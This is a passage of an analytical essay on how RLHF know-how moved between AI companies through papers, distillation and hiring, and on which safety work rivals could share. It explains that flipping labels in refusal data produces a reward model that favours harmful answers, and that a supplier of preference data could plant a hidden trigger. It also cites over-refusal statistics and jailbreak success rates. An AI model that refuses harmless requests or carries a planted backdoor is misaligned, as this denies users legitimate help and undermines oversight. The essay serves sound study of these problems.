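By late November, US chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation were together slowing Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes one expected delay to computing alone. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to leave 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Because both restrictions tightened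 at about the same time, we can't tell from GLM-5.5's delay how much Z.ai depended on copying.

### How far behind are the open models?

Several of the accused companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese developers could fall nine months behind their competitors because of chip controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. This implies that they were less than nine months behind in late November.

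We would expect a lag of less than nine months if companies could copy a new model soon after its release, but also if Moonshot's researchers were nearly as good as their American competitors and had read the same papers. Benchmarks may understate the gap, because copiers can concentrate on the abilities that benchmarks test. The imitators fooled the crowd workers in much the same way in 2023.

### How long does know-how protect a company?

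If rivals can copy a model's behaviour by training on its answers, know-how gives a company a lead only until it releases the model, plus the time a rival needs to collect the answers and train on them. A company can keep its lead by not releasing the model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. But a company that withholds its best model gives up much of what the public would have paid for it.

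Copying also leaves a developer dependent on its rivals. It gets the results of their decisions without learning how to notice the next fault or what to ask labelers for, so it needs a new model to copy for each advance. If the leading companies cut off access, it must learn to do that work itself. It would at least start with a strong assistant that it could use to judge answers and generate data, which OpenAI did not have in 2021.

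Making Alpaca from text-davinci-003 cost about $600, which would not have paid for making text-davinci-003 itself. The low price of copying is therefore evidence that know-how protects a company only weakly, but it is poor evidence of how much know-how the original work took.

Rivals could have tried to copy the behaviour before ChatGPT, because OpenAI's instruction-following models and a free base model, GPT-J, had both been available since 2021. But the popular imitators came only in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted such an assistant and Meta had released LLaMA, a much better base model. Alpaca appeared less than three weeks after LLaMA. Its makers had no labeling operation and hadn't hired anyone from OpenAI, so before then they had probably lacked a good base model or a reason to try.

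## Did hiring experienced staff decide which companies caught up?

A company that wants to learn the skill behind a rival's model, rather than just copy its behaviour, can try to hire people who have done the work before. If tacit know-how mattered a lot, OpenAI's former staff should have been valuable to its rivals, and companies without them should have struggled.

Schulman, who was leading post-training at OpenAI in 2024, told Patel that the tacit and organizational knowledge involved made post-training "something of a moat". He said "It's not trivial to spin this up immediately", but he thought others could build the same skills eventually, or catch up by distillation.

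Schulman noticed that the companies with the most serious pre-training efforts also had the most serious post-training ones. Experience would explain this if both kinds of work needed the same sort of experienced organisation. Money would produce the same pattern, since a company that can afford to train a large base model can also afford labelers, experiments and good researchers. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to look at companies that had experience or money but not both.

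### Anthropic began with OpenAI's people

Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next* (Thompson, 2023) lists seven founders. All had worked at OpenAI, and five had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

Anthropic had a working assistant before ChatGPT came out. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety*, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Thompson dates the end of that training to August, still three months before ChatGPT. Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Claude back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", according to NDTV's *Anthropic had an early version of Claude 1 before ChatGPT*. When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between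 Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By its own assessment, then, the 2022 version had evidently been ahead of anything the public could use.

Anthropic took between 15 and 19 months after incorporation to build an assistant, including the time it needed to train a base model and find labelers. This is the best evidence that experienced staff speed things up. But the founders had experience both with human feedback and with building GPT-3, and a new company needed both, so we can't tell from Anthropic's speed how much each contributed.

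The founders left OpenAI around December 2020, a month before it first offered instruction-following models to developers. They missed nearly two years of the work that led to ChatGPT, including most of OpenAI's refinements to labeling, so they could not have brought its latest settings with them.

### Google had the experience but released later

Google's DeepMind laboratory helped to invent human-feedback training, and three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked there. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on applying the method to text, later moved to DeepMind. In September 2022, he and his colleagues presented Sparrow, an assistant trained on people's preferences and their judgments of whether it had broken any of 23 rules. Its answers to factual questions were plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time, and people who tried to trick it into breaking a rule succeeded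 8% of the time. DeepMind published these results two months before ChatGPT's launch but did not open Sparrow to the public.

A separate part of Google had built LaMDA, a chatbot that the public could try in a restricted form from 2022. Google's first openly available competitor to ChatGPT was Bard, released in March 2023. Until then, Google had limited Bard to hand-picked testers, including about 80,000 of its own employees, according to Fortune (2023).

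Google's leaders have mostly blamed the delay on caution. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, cited worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist messages in 2016. Executives gave a similar explanation in December 2022 when employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, according to a news report on Slashdot. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported. He argued that Google had faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

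Google also fell behind partly because it gave language models low priority. In the talk *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (Stanford eCorner, 2025), Google's co-founder said the company had "messed up" by investing too little in computing after its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He said it was also "too scared" to show people a chatbot because chatbots say dumb things. Google changed course only after ChatGPT appeared, telling one of its AI teams to prioritise a response, according to an internal memo described by Fortune (2023).

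These explanations suit Google, because a company would rather seem careful than incapable. They are also hard to separate from a lack of human-feedback training. Pichai said in April 2026 that the internal version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic", according to PPC Land, and reducing toxic answers is one purpose of that training. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) also attributes to him the explanation that the model had not had enough RLHF. PPC Land's longer account of the same interview doesn't include that remark, so it may be the newspaper's interpretation. Either way, a company that feared its chatbot's worst answers had a strong reason to want what Sparrow's team knew.

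Sparrow's team worked at DeepMind, which had the same parent company as the Google Brain research group but was a separate organisation until Google merged the two in April 2023. Employing people with the right experience was evidently not enough to release a product. Schulman's phrase "organizational knowledge" may be the more useful half of his claim, since a company can lack such knowledge even when its individual researchers know what to do.

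Google's first attempts were also weak by at least one measure. In July 2023, raters working for Meta strongly preferred Meta's new assistant to a chat model from Google's PaLM family. The largest PaLM 2 base model outscored Meta's on a standard multiple-choice exam, 78.3% to 68.9%, but the chat model the raters saw was a smaller member of the family, and Meta had chosen the prompts. Google's post-training therefore may not have been at fault.

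### Meta and DeepSeek worked largely from papers

Meta is the clearest example of a company that caught up by reading its rivals' publications. For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) took the reward-model loss from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and the reinforcement-learning scheme from its 2020 summarization paper. Until the fourth of their five versions, they used no PPO and instead fine-tuned the model on whichever of its own answers the reward model scored highest, a technique they credit to Anthropic and earlier work. They also used comparisons released by OpenAI and Anthropic to start training their reward models while their vendors collected new ones.

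Meta's own additions were easy to write down. One used the labelers' statements of how much better the preferred answer was. The team subtracted a margin $m$ inside the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin is larger when the labeler found one answer significantly better. If the two scores differ by 1, the loss without a margin is about 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Another addition was separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict.

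Other problems took judgment to find. The team discovered by reading its output that the third version of the assistant had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Each version had been learning only from the previous version's answers, so some abilities were fading. Mixing in the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this. Generating answers during PPO was also about 20 times too slow, which the team traced to how they had spread the model across machines. Meta's engineers learned these things on the job, though they were not beginners. Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, had published research in 2020 on related ways of training text generators.

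Meta's largest Llama 2 assistant was about level with ChatGPT in ordinary conversation. On roughly 4,000 prompts, raters preferred Meta's assistant 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the other 31.5% ties. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, where Meta would probably have done worse. Its base model scored 29.9% on a programming test, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but the two were within about a point of each other on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. Meta's assistant therefore matched ChatGPT in areas where its base model was already level with GPT-3.5, which seems to leave little gap that OpenAI's secret skill could explain.

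DeepSeek had even less apparent access to OpenAI's experience. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded the company in 2023, and it released a 67-billion-parameter chat model that November. DeepSeek trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and reported that it beat GPT-3.5 on open-ended questions. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its next major model had come back from overseas. He described the team as recent graduates, doctoral students and people a few years into their careers. A later study by Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

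DeepSeek may have been helped by training on ChatGPT's answers, which anyone could do by late 2023. It also had its founder's hedge fund, which had bought thousands of advanced chips before the United States restricted their sale. The case therefore suggests that a company with computing power could do without experienced recruits by the end of 2023, but it does not show that a company could have done so in 2021.

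### What the dates can and cannot show

All four companies could read the same papers. They differed in the other things a newcomer might need.

| Company | First general assistant | Strong base model when ChatGPT launched | Earlier work on RLHF | Former OpenAI staff | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, trained in spring 2022 and released in March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, its founders | Anthropic for training |
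| Google | Bard, March 2023 | Yes | Yes, at DeepMind | Yes, at DeepMind | Fortune |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | No, Llama followed in February 2023 | Related work only | None known to have led the project | Touvron and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat, November 2023 | Not yet founded | None | None known | DeepSeek |

If catching up means matching ChatGPT rather than just releasing a chatbot, Bard's release date is too early to use for Google. A safer date is December 2023, when Google launched Gemini and reported that its middle-sized version beat GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks. By that standard, Google was the last of the four companies to catch up, a few days after DeepSeek, despite its years of experience.

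Experience looks more valuable if we compare when each company had an assistant than if we compare how long each took to build one. Anthropic had one several months before ChatGPT's launch, while Meta was nearly eight months behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek a year. But Anthropic needed at least 15 months from when it started, whereas Meta trained both the Llama 2 base model and the assistant in about six, and DeepSeek released its assistant within months of its founding.

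However, the later starters had an easier task. Meta already had an earlier Llama model and two large computing clusters, and DeepSeek inherited machines and engineers. Both could also read detailed accounts of InstructGPT and of Anthropic's assistant. Those accounts didn't exist when Anthropic began, but by 2023 some of what its founders knew in 2021 was in print. The dates are consistent with experienced staff mattering most at the beginning and then becoming easier to replace.

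The dates fit other explanations too. Every company had the papers, but companies could differ in whether they had a strong base model, experience with RLHF, and former OpenAI staff. Those three conditions can combine in eight ways, so four companies are too few to separate their effects. Anthropic and Google match on all three but have very different histories. Each company also chose when to try and when to release, so the dates partly reflect ambition and willingness to take risks.

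Looking only at companies that succeeded also leaves out those that hired experienced staff but did not succeed. David Luan, a former vice-president at OpenAI, co-founded Adept in 2022 with researchers from Google. Adept set out to build models that operate software, and it never released a general assistant that matched ChatGPT. Amazon hired Luan and much of his team in 2024.

### What were employers paying for?

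Companies' offers to researchers might show how much they valued know-how. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior leaders could expect that much. The following month the *New York Times* reported that Meta had agreed to pay a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. That averages over $60 million a year, or about 40% of what Google paid Scale for data in 2024.

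Deitke was known for models that handle images as well as text, not for human-feedback training. Several of the most expensive recruits were also known for work other than human-feedback training. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. At OpenAI, high pay extended well beyond specialists. Its average stock award for 2025 was reportedly about $1.5 million per employee, for a workforce of around 4,000.

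A memo that Mark Zuckerberg sent to Meta's staff in June 2025 gives a rough idea of the expertise the company was hiring. It named 11 recruits to his new AI laboratory and summarised their past work, mentioning post-training for only three of them. Others had worked on pre-training, speech, image generation or the systems that serve models to users. Post-training was also a broad label by then, and much of it was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rather than human feedback. None of these reports shows how much extra companies paid for knowing how to collect and use human preferences.

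Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 with John Schulman and Barret Zoph, who had led post-training at OpenAI. That July, before the company had a product, investors put in about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. They were paying almost entirely for people with unusual experience in post-training. The company's first product, released in October 2025, was Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune open models made by others, so the founders needed someone else's base model to use their skill quickly.

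The best-known moves came too late to explain how Anthropic caught up. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, and John Schulman followed in August but stayed only about six months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had already overtaken GPT-4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that March.

Meta's hiring in 2025 was a better test, because the company was behind when it began. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that April, although Meta had years of experience and had published more about human-feedback training than almost anyone. Evidently, Meta had either not gained a lasting skill from its earlier success with Llama 2 or lost that skill when staff left. In April 2026 the new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The new staff may well have made the difference, but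 Meta also spent about $72 billion on data centers and other capital in 2025 and rebuilt both its pre-training and its post-training.

Google's recovery is similarly ambiguous. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the return of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, "fantastic", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also credits their involvement with helping to secure the resources for training large models. Brin had been programming alongside the Gemini team. On this account, Google mainly needed its leaders to treat the work as urgent, which supports Brin's explanation for the delay.

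### What the lawsuits were about

California, where most of these companies are based, makes it unusually easy for employees to take their know-how to a competitor. Its courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and they won't block a move merely because the employee will inevitably use what she knows. An employer can still sue over specific trade secrets. The law therefore protects codified detail much better than tacit know-how, and the recent lawsuits reflect this.

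In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models. A federal judge barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while the parties dealt with the files. The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain source code and details of how xAI builds and runs its data centers. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not adequately alleged that OpenAI told them to take anything or used what they took.

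Scale also sued its rival Mercor in September 2025, accusing a salesman who had moved to Mercor of taking more than 100 documents about Scale's customers and strategy. Mercor said it had no interest in using them. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the chips and software in Google's data centers while he worked with Chinese start-ups.

None of these disputes centred on a method for human-feedback training. This may be because companies don't think such methods are worth stealing, but lawsuits are also a poor way to detect skill that moves with staff, because a plaintiff has to identify what the defendant took. A researcher can remember which warning signs to distrust without copying any files.

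Britain lets employers keep skilled staff away from rivals for longer. In April 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind had agreements barring some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while Google continued to pay them. Google presumably thought that their knowledge was valuable and that much of it would be out of date after a year.

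## Which parts of safety work can rivals share without transferring capability?

The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who published human-feedback training in 2017 saw it partly as safety work, because it let people teach a machine goals that nobody could write as a formula. It also made chatbots much more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) names it as a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that work on safety also improves the model's performance. Rival companies that want to help each other with safety need to know which kinds of help have this side effect.

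### Papers, people and missing skill

If most of the commercial value came from know-how, a company could publish its safety methods without helping its rivals much. The risk would come from joint teams, shared code and staff exchanges, which would pass on that know-how. If the value came from the published idea, publishing the paper would give rivals that value, so a company that wanted to protect its lead would have to delay or withhold it.

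The evidence from human-feedback training is mixed. Outsiders took more than three years to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 summarization result with human ratings, though hardly anyone was trying for much of that time. Meta, working largely from its rivals' papers, trained both Llama 2 and its assistant in about six months. A published method is apparently worth a lot only to a company that has a base model, computing power and a reason to try it. OpenAI could not take its papers back once Meta had all three, so a company deciding whether to publish has to consider what its readers will have in a few years as well as what they have now.

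If the commercial value lay in know-how, rivals may be unable to get a published method to work, as happened to the British laboratories that tried to build a laser from written sources alone. The paper would then give them little capability, but also little safety, because the same training run produces both the refusals and the useful answers.

A half-working safety method may be harder to notice than a laser that doesn't work. Two of the training runs by Huang and colleagues scored highest on the measure they were training for but produced the worst summaries. A company that made the same mistake with a safety method could release a dangerous model while believing it had followed the published procedure. A separate test, in which another model compared the summaries with human-written ones, exposed the bad runs. A company that publishes a safety method would therefore help its rivals more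 by also publishing a test that shows when the method has failed.

### What a rival would gain from each kind of help

The table below gives rough estimates of how much capability two kinds of rival would gain from shared safety work. The stronger rival trains its own large base models and has an experienced post-training team, as Google and Meta do. The weaker one has a few engineers and fine-tunes someone else's open model. Nobody has measured these gains directly, so the estimates are based on what happened when companies and researchers obtained similar material in the past.

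| What a company shares | Stronger rival's safety | Stronger rival's product | Weaker rival's safety | Weaker rival's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results on the rival's model | Large, since it can fix the faults | Small | Moderate, since it may not know how to fix them | Small |
| Incident reports | Large | Very small | Moderate | Very small |
| Evaluation methods | Moderate | Small, unless they show how to draw out hidden abilities | Large | Moderate, since a good test also guides training |
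| Behaviour specifications | Small | Very small | Moderate | Small |
| Labeling instructions | Small | Small | Moderate | Moderate |
| Preference data | Small | Small | Large for refusals, doubtful for helpfulness | Small for refusals, large for helpfulness |
| Reward models | Small | Small | Moderate | Large |
| Training code | Small | Moderate if it is new | Moderate | Large |
| Staff time | Large | Large | Large | Large, if it can afford the computing |

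Test results are well suited to sharing because they don't transfer the skill that produced them. Noticing faults was the part of OpenAI's work that no manual could teach. A rival that receives a report of a fault can correct it without learning how the other company found it. Correcting a safety fault also won't do much to win customers.

Sharing a reward model transfers capability, at least to a weaker rival. The larger reward model that Ivison and colleagues trained raised scores a good deal just by picking the best of 16 answers, with no further training of the assistant. A small company that downloaded such a model could have improved its assistant the same day, though it would have had to generate 16 answers for each one it used.

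If rivals exchanged staff for safety work, it would be hard to keep those people's skills from helping with other work too. Someone who knows how to collect comparisons of answers about dangerous chemistry also knows how to collect comparisons of cover letters.

What companies disclose suggests that they consider the details more valuable than the method. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most describe the format of labelers' judgments and how the developer used the resulting data, but they give much less detail about how the developer selected and trained the labelers, chose the prompts or filtered the data. Chalkidis notes that companies may keep the data itself private because it gives them a competitive edge.

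Companies may have other motives for secrecy, though. Chalkidis also suspects that silence about labelers obscures the labor behind the models, and a company might prefer not to discuss labelers' pay or working conditions even if a rival could learn nothing from them. Casper and colleagues want companies to disclose more about their human-feedback training so that outsiders can hold them to account. An auditor who wants to know why a model has a particular bias would start with who the labelers were and what they were told, and a rival would like to see those details too.

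### Two preference datasets

The table needs a split entry for preference data because its effect depends on what the comparisons are about. The data Anthropic released after its 2022 paper included both main kinds. About 42,000 comparisons were about harmlessness, mostly in conversations where labelers had tried to provoke bad behaviour, and about 118,000 were about helpfulness.

Meta, a stronger rival, used both sets to get its reward models started and kept all the harmlessness comparisons in the mixture for its safety reward model. But by the end it had about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, more than 30 times the size of Anthropic's harmlessness set. The shared data probably saved Meta some time at the start and had little effect on the quality of the finished assistant.

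A weaker rival would gain much more safety from the refusal data, because it may have no labelers and may not want to pay people to read requests for bomb recipes. The data could even make its product worse. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that refusal training cuts the number the model complies with from 60 to 5. If the model also starts refusing 3% of the other 9,900 requests, the company prevents 55 harmful answers but turns down 297 harmless requests. Even skilled teams have this problem. The largest Llama 2 assistant refused outright more than a third of the 250 questions in XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process.

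Refusal data is worth more commercially when fear of bad answers keeps a product off the market. Google's executives gave this fear as a reason for holding back their chatbot before ChatGPT's launch. If they meant it, a good refusal dataset in 2021 could have been worth more to Google than any amount of data on writing cover letters. By 2026 all the leading companies can train a model to refuse, so the same dataset would be worth very little to a stronger rival.

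Refusal data has a danger of its own, which follows from the reward-model loss. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the refusal and $y_l$ is the harmful answer, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Someone who swaps the two labels and trains a new reward model $s$ minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_l)-s(x,y_w)\big)$$

Setting $s=-r$ turns this back into the original loss. The negative of the reward model that best fits the original data therefore fits the swapped data equally well, and it gives the most harmful answers the highest scores. Anyone with the dataset can swap the labels in one line of code. OpenAI's team did something similar by accident in 2019, when they reversed the sign of the reward. For Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, labelers picked the more harmful of two answers, and Anthropic reversed the labels for training.

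The rejected answers can also be dangerous to read if they contain working instructions. A company could deal with both problems by sharing only the prompts and the refusals. The recipient would then have to generate its own bad answers or train only on the refusals.

A lab that receives a rival's dataset also takes a risk. Casper and colleagues warn that a malicious labeler could plant a hidden trigger in the finished model by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears, though they say it is unclear how feasible this is. A rival that supplied the whole dataset would be better placed to try this than a single labeler, and the recipient would have to check thousands of comparisons without knowing what pattern to look for.

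General helpfulness data transfers capability much more directly. UltraFeedback, for example, improved both the Tülu team's models and Hugging Face's Zephyr. Such data can also make a model less safe, as one set of Chatbot Arena votes did in the Tülu experiments.

A company that cared only about its rivals' safety would therefore give away refusal data and keep the rest. But refusal data doesn't work well alone. Some of Anthropic's early models learned to be so cautious that they answered mildly sensitive questions by recommending therapy. Meta found that its safety reward model became more accurate when about a tenth of its data concerned helpfulness. A recipient needs some helpfulness data to learn when not to refuse, but the public collections are probably good enough for that, so the giver can keep its own.

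### What companies have shared

In the clearest case of direct cooperation between rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025, and they published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks.

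Neither company had to reveal how it trained its models. Each used the programming interface that paying customers use, with some safeguards relaxed. But a company also needs that interface for distillation. At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding tools. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests. Volume partly distinguishes the two uses. A safety test might take thousands of exchanges, while Anthropic later accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million.

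The exercise also had limits as safety work. Each company had designed its tests with its own models in mind, so a difference in scores could reflect an unfamiliar format. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. Still, each company got an independent look at its models' faults, and probably neither could have used the results to take customers from the other, except by quoting them in advertisements.

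The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, has made a more permanent arrangement. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could let someone bypass a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and AI abilities that could cause large-scale harm. These categories correspond roughly to the incident reports and test results in the table. The agreement doesn't cover training methods or preference data.

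Who joins the agreement matters as much as which subjects it covers. All six members are large American companies, so they are stronger rivals that can act on a report of a flaw. The agreement does not include the companies that would gain most from better tests and refusal data, or the Chinese developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI released its Model Spec in May 2024, said it would guide the people who labeled its data, and put a later version in the public domain. Anthropic published the principles in Claude's constitution in 2023 and a much longer version, also free to copy, in January 2026. The companies probably would not have given these documents away if they contained much of their advantage.

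Written specifications may transfer little capability because companies already agree on the general aims. Chalkidis found that every developer he examined wanted its models to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but that developers rarely explained what should happen when these aims conflict. The hard part is applying a specification to thousands of difficult cases. AI feedback makes that easier, since a judge model can compare answers with the text. Hugging Face did this in early 2024 with an open model and Anthropic's 2023 principles. A weaker rival can therefore get more from a written specification than it could in 2022, when it would have needed a team of labelers to apply one.

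Competition law gives companies another reason to limit what they share. Companies that know each other's methods and plans have less reason to push ahead, so the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors count future product features that matter to consumers among the most sensitive information, alongside prices and capacity. The EU's rules on joint research, which allow much of it, define know-how as practical information "resulting from experience and testing" that is secret, substantial and described in enough detail to identify. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after technical talks about cleaning diesel exhaust turned into an agreement not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. American companies have less guidance. In December 2024, US agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000, and they were still working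 on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports a bill to stop this uncertainty from deterring legitimate work. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) would rather have official guidance than an exemption, but they were asked about agreements to slow the release of new abilities, which are legally riskier than sharing test results.

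### Evidence that only an assessor could see

A company can also show sensitive material to an outsider who isn't a competitor. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, used Anthropic's internal data and documents to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

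METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and could speed up its competitors' work. Some of it was hard to describe without revealing it. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing.

In late November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public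 safety.

An earlier project had gone more smoothly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents inside the companies starting to operate without permission. METR reported that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

The difference in subject probably explains much of this. Revealing a weakness in how a company supervises its agents is embarrassing, but it doesn't help a competitor build a better model. Evidence about which uses of AI speed up research might, because the competitor could skip the experiments that found nothing. Buyers of a vendor's standard datasets similarly learn which kinds of task are worth training on. If Anthropic is right about the danger, some of its advantage lies in facts that fit in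 a sentence or a chart, which a rival could use without hiring Anthropic's staff.

We can't check Anthropic's claim because the evidence for it is redacted, and the company has commercial reasons to redact too much. METR's access did at least let it disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

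An arrangement like this gives rivals almost no capability, but it doesn't make their models safer either, because they see only the conclusions. It mainly benefits governments and the public, who learn something about the risk from someone other than the company, provided they trust the assessor.

### What could rival governments share?

Governments face a harder version of the same choice, because they worry about weapons and sabotage as well as market share. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a geopolitical rival on AI safety. Cooperation might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research against these risks.

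They judge verification methods to be one of the two easiest areas to share. Verification here means checking a claim that someone has already made. Confirming that a model learned from a particular dataset need not reveal anything new, whereas finding out what data it learned from would. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors could still see too much, since counting chips at a data center might also show them how the owner guards the building.

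Rivals can also share protocols, such as safety frameworks, standards for reporting incidents and rules for protecting a model's parameters from theft. These mostly record what all sides already know, so sharing them gives away little. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead.

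Bucknall and colleagues think infrastructure and evaluation methods are harder to share safely, but still worth considering. Computing power bought for safety research can train any model. Evaluations often include techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and these can be very easy to reuse. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. All of its value was in the idea, since a rival could copy it after reading four words. Bucknall and colleagues consider the software that runs evaluations safer to share than tests of dangerous abilities, and tests for false or biased answers safer than tests of hacking skill.

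These are reasoned judgments about risk. They do not compare how much safety each kind of cooperation would bring, and the case for protocols looks weakest on that measure. A protocol that is easy to share because everyone already knows what is in it may not make anyone much safer, though it could still help by committing each side to do what it knows it should.

The most encouraging precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The links did not make a weapon more powerful, and Soviet engineers could apply the idea without American help. Human-feedback training, by contrast, improves the product and takes practice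 to use well. RAND adds that in the nuclear case, earlier contact between experts helped make later cooperation possible, so the meetings most likely to leak know-how may also be the ones that build trust.

### Is human-feedback training a good guide?

Someone could object that human-feedback training is too unusual to teach general lessons about safety work. It trains a model to do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. Most of its difficulties involved labelers and unstable reinforcement learning, and a technique that uses neither may be easy to copy from a paper.

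Constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic described in early 2025, support this objection. These separate models screen an assistant's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. In Anthropic's tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the cost of running the assistant by about 24% and made it refuse slightly more ordinary requests. A rival that copied the whole system would have a safer product that was more expensive to run and no more capable, so it would not matter to Anthropic whether the value lay in the idea or the know-how.

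The history of human-feedback training can still help companies decide which questions to ask before sharing a safety technique. One is whether the technique helps a model with ordinary requests. Classifiers don't, so companies can share them freely, apart from details that would help an attacker evade them. Human-feedback training and "think step by step" do, so a company also has to ask what the recipient still lacks. For human-feedback training, there is an unusually long public record of outsiders rebuilding the technique. They found that most of what they were missing could be written down, and that the rest took months to learn.

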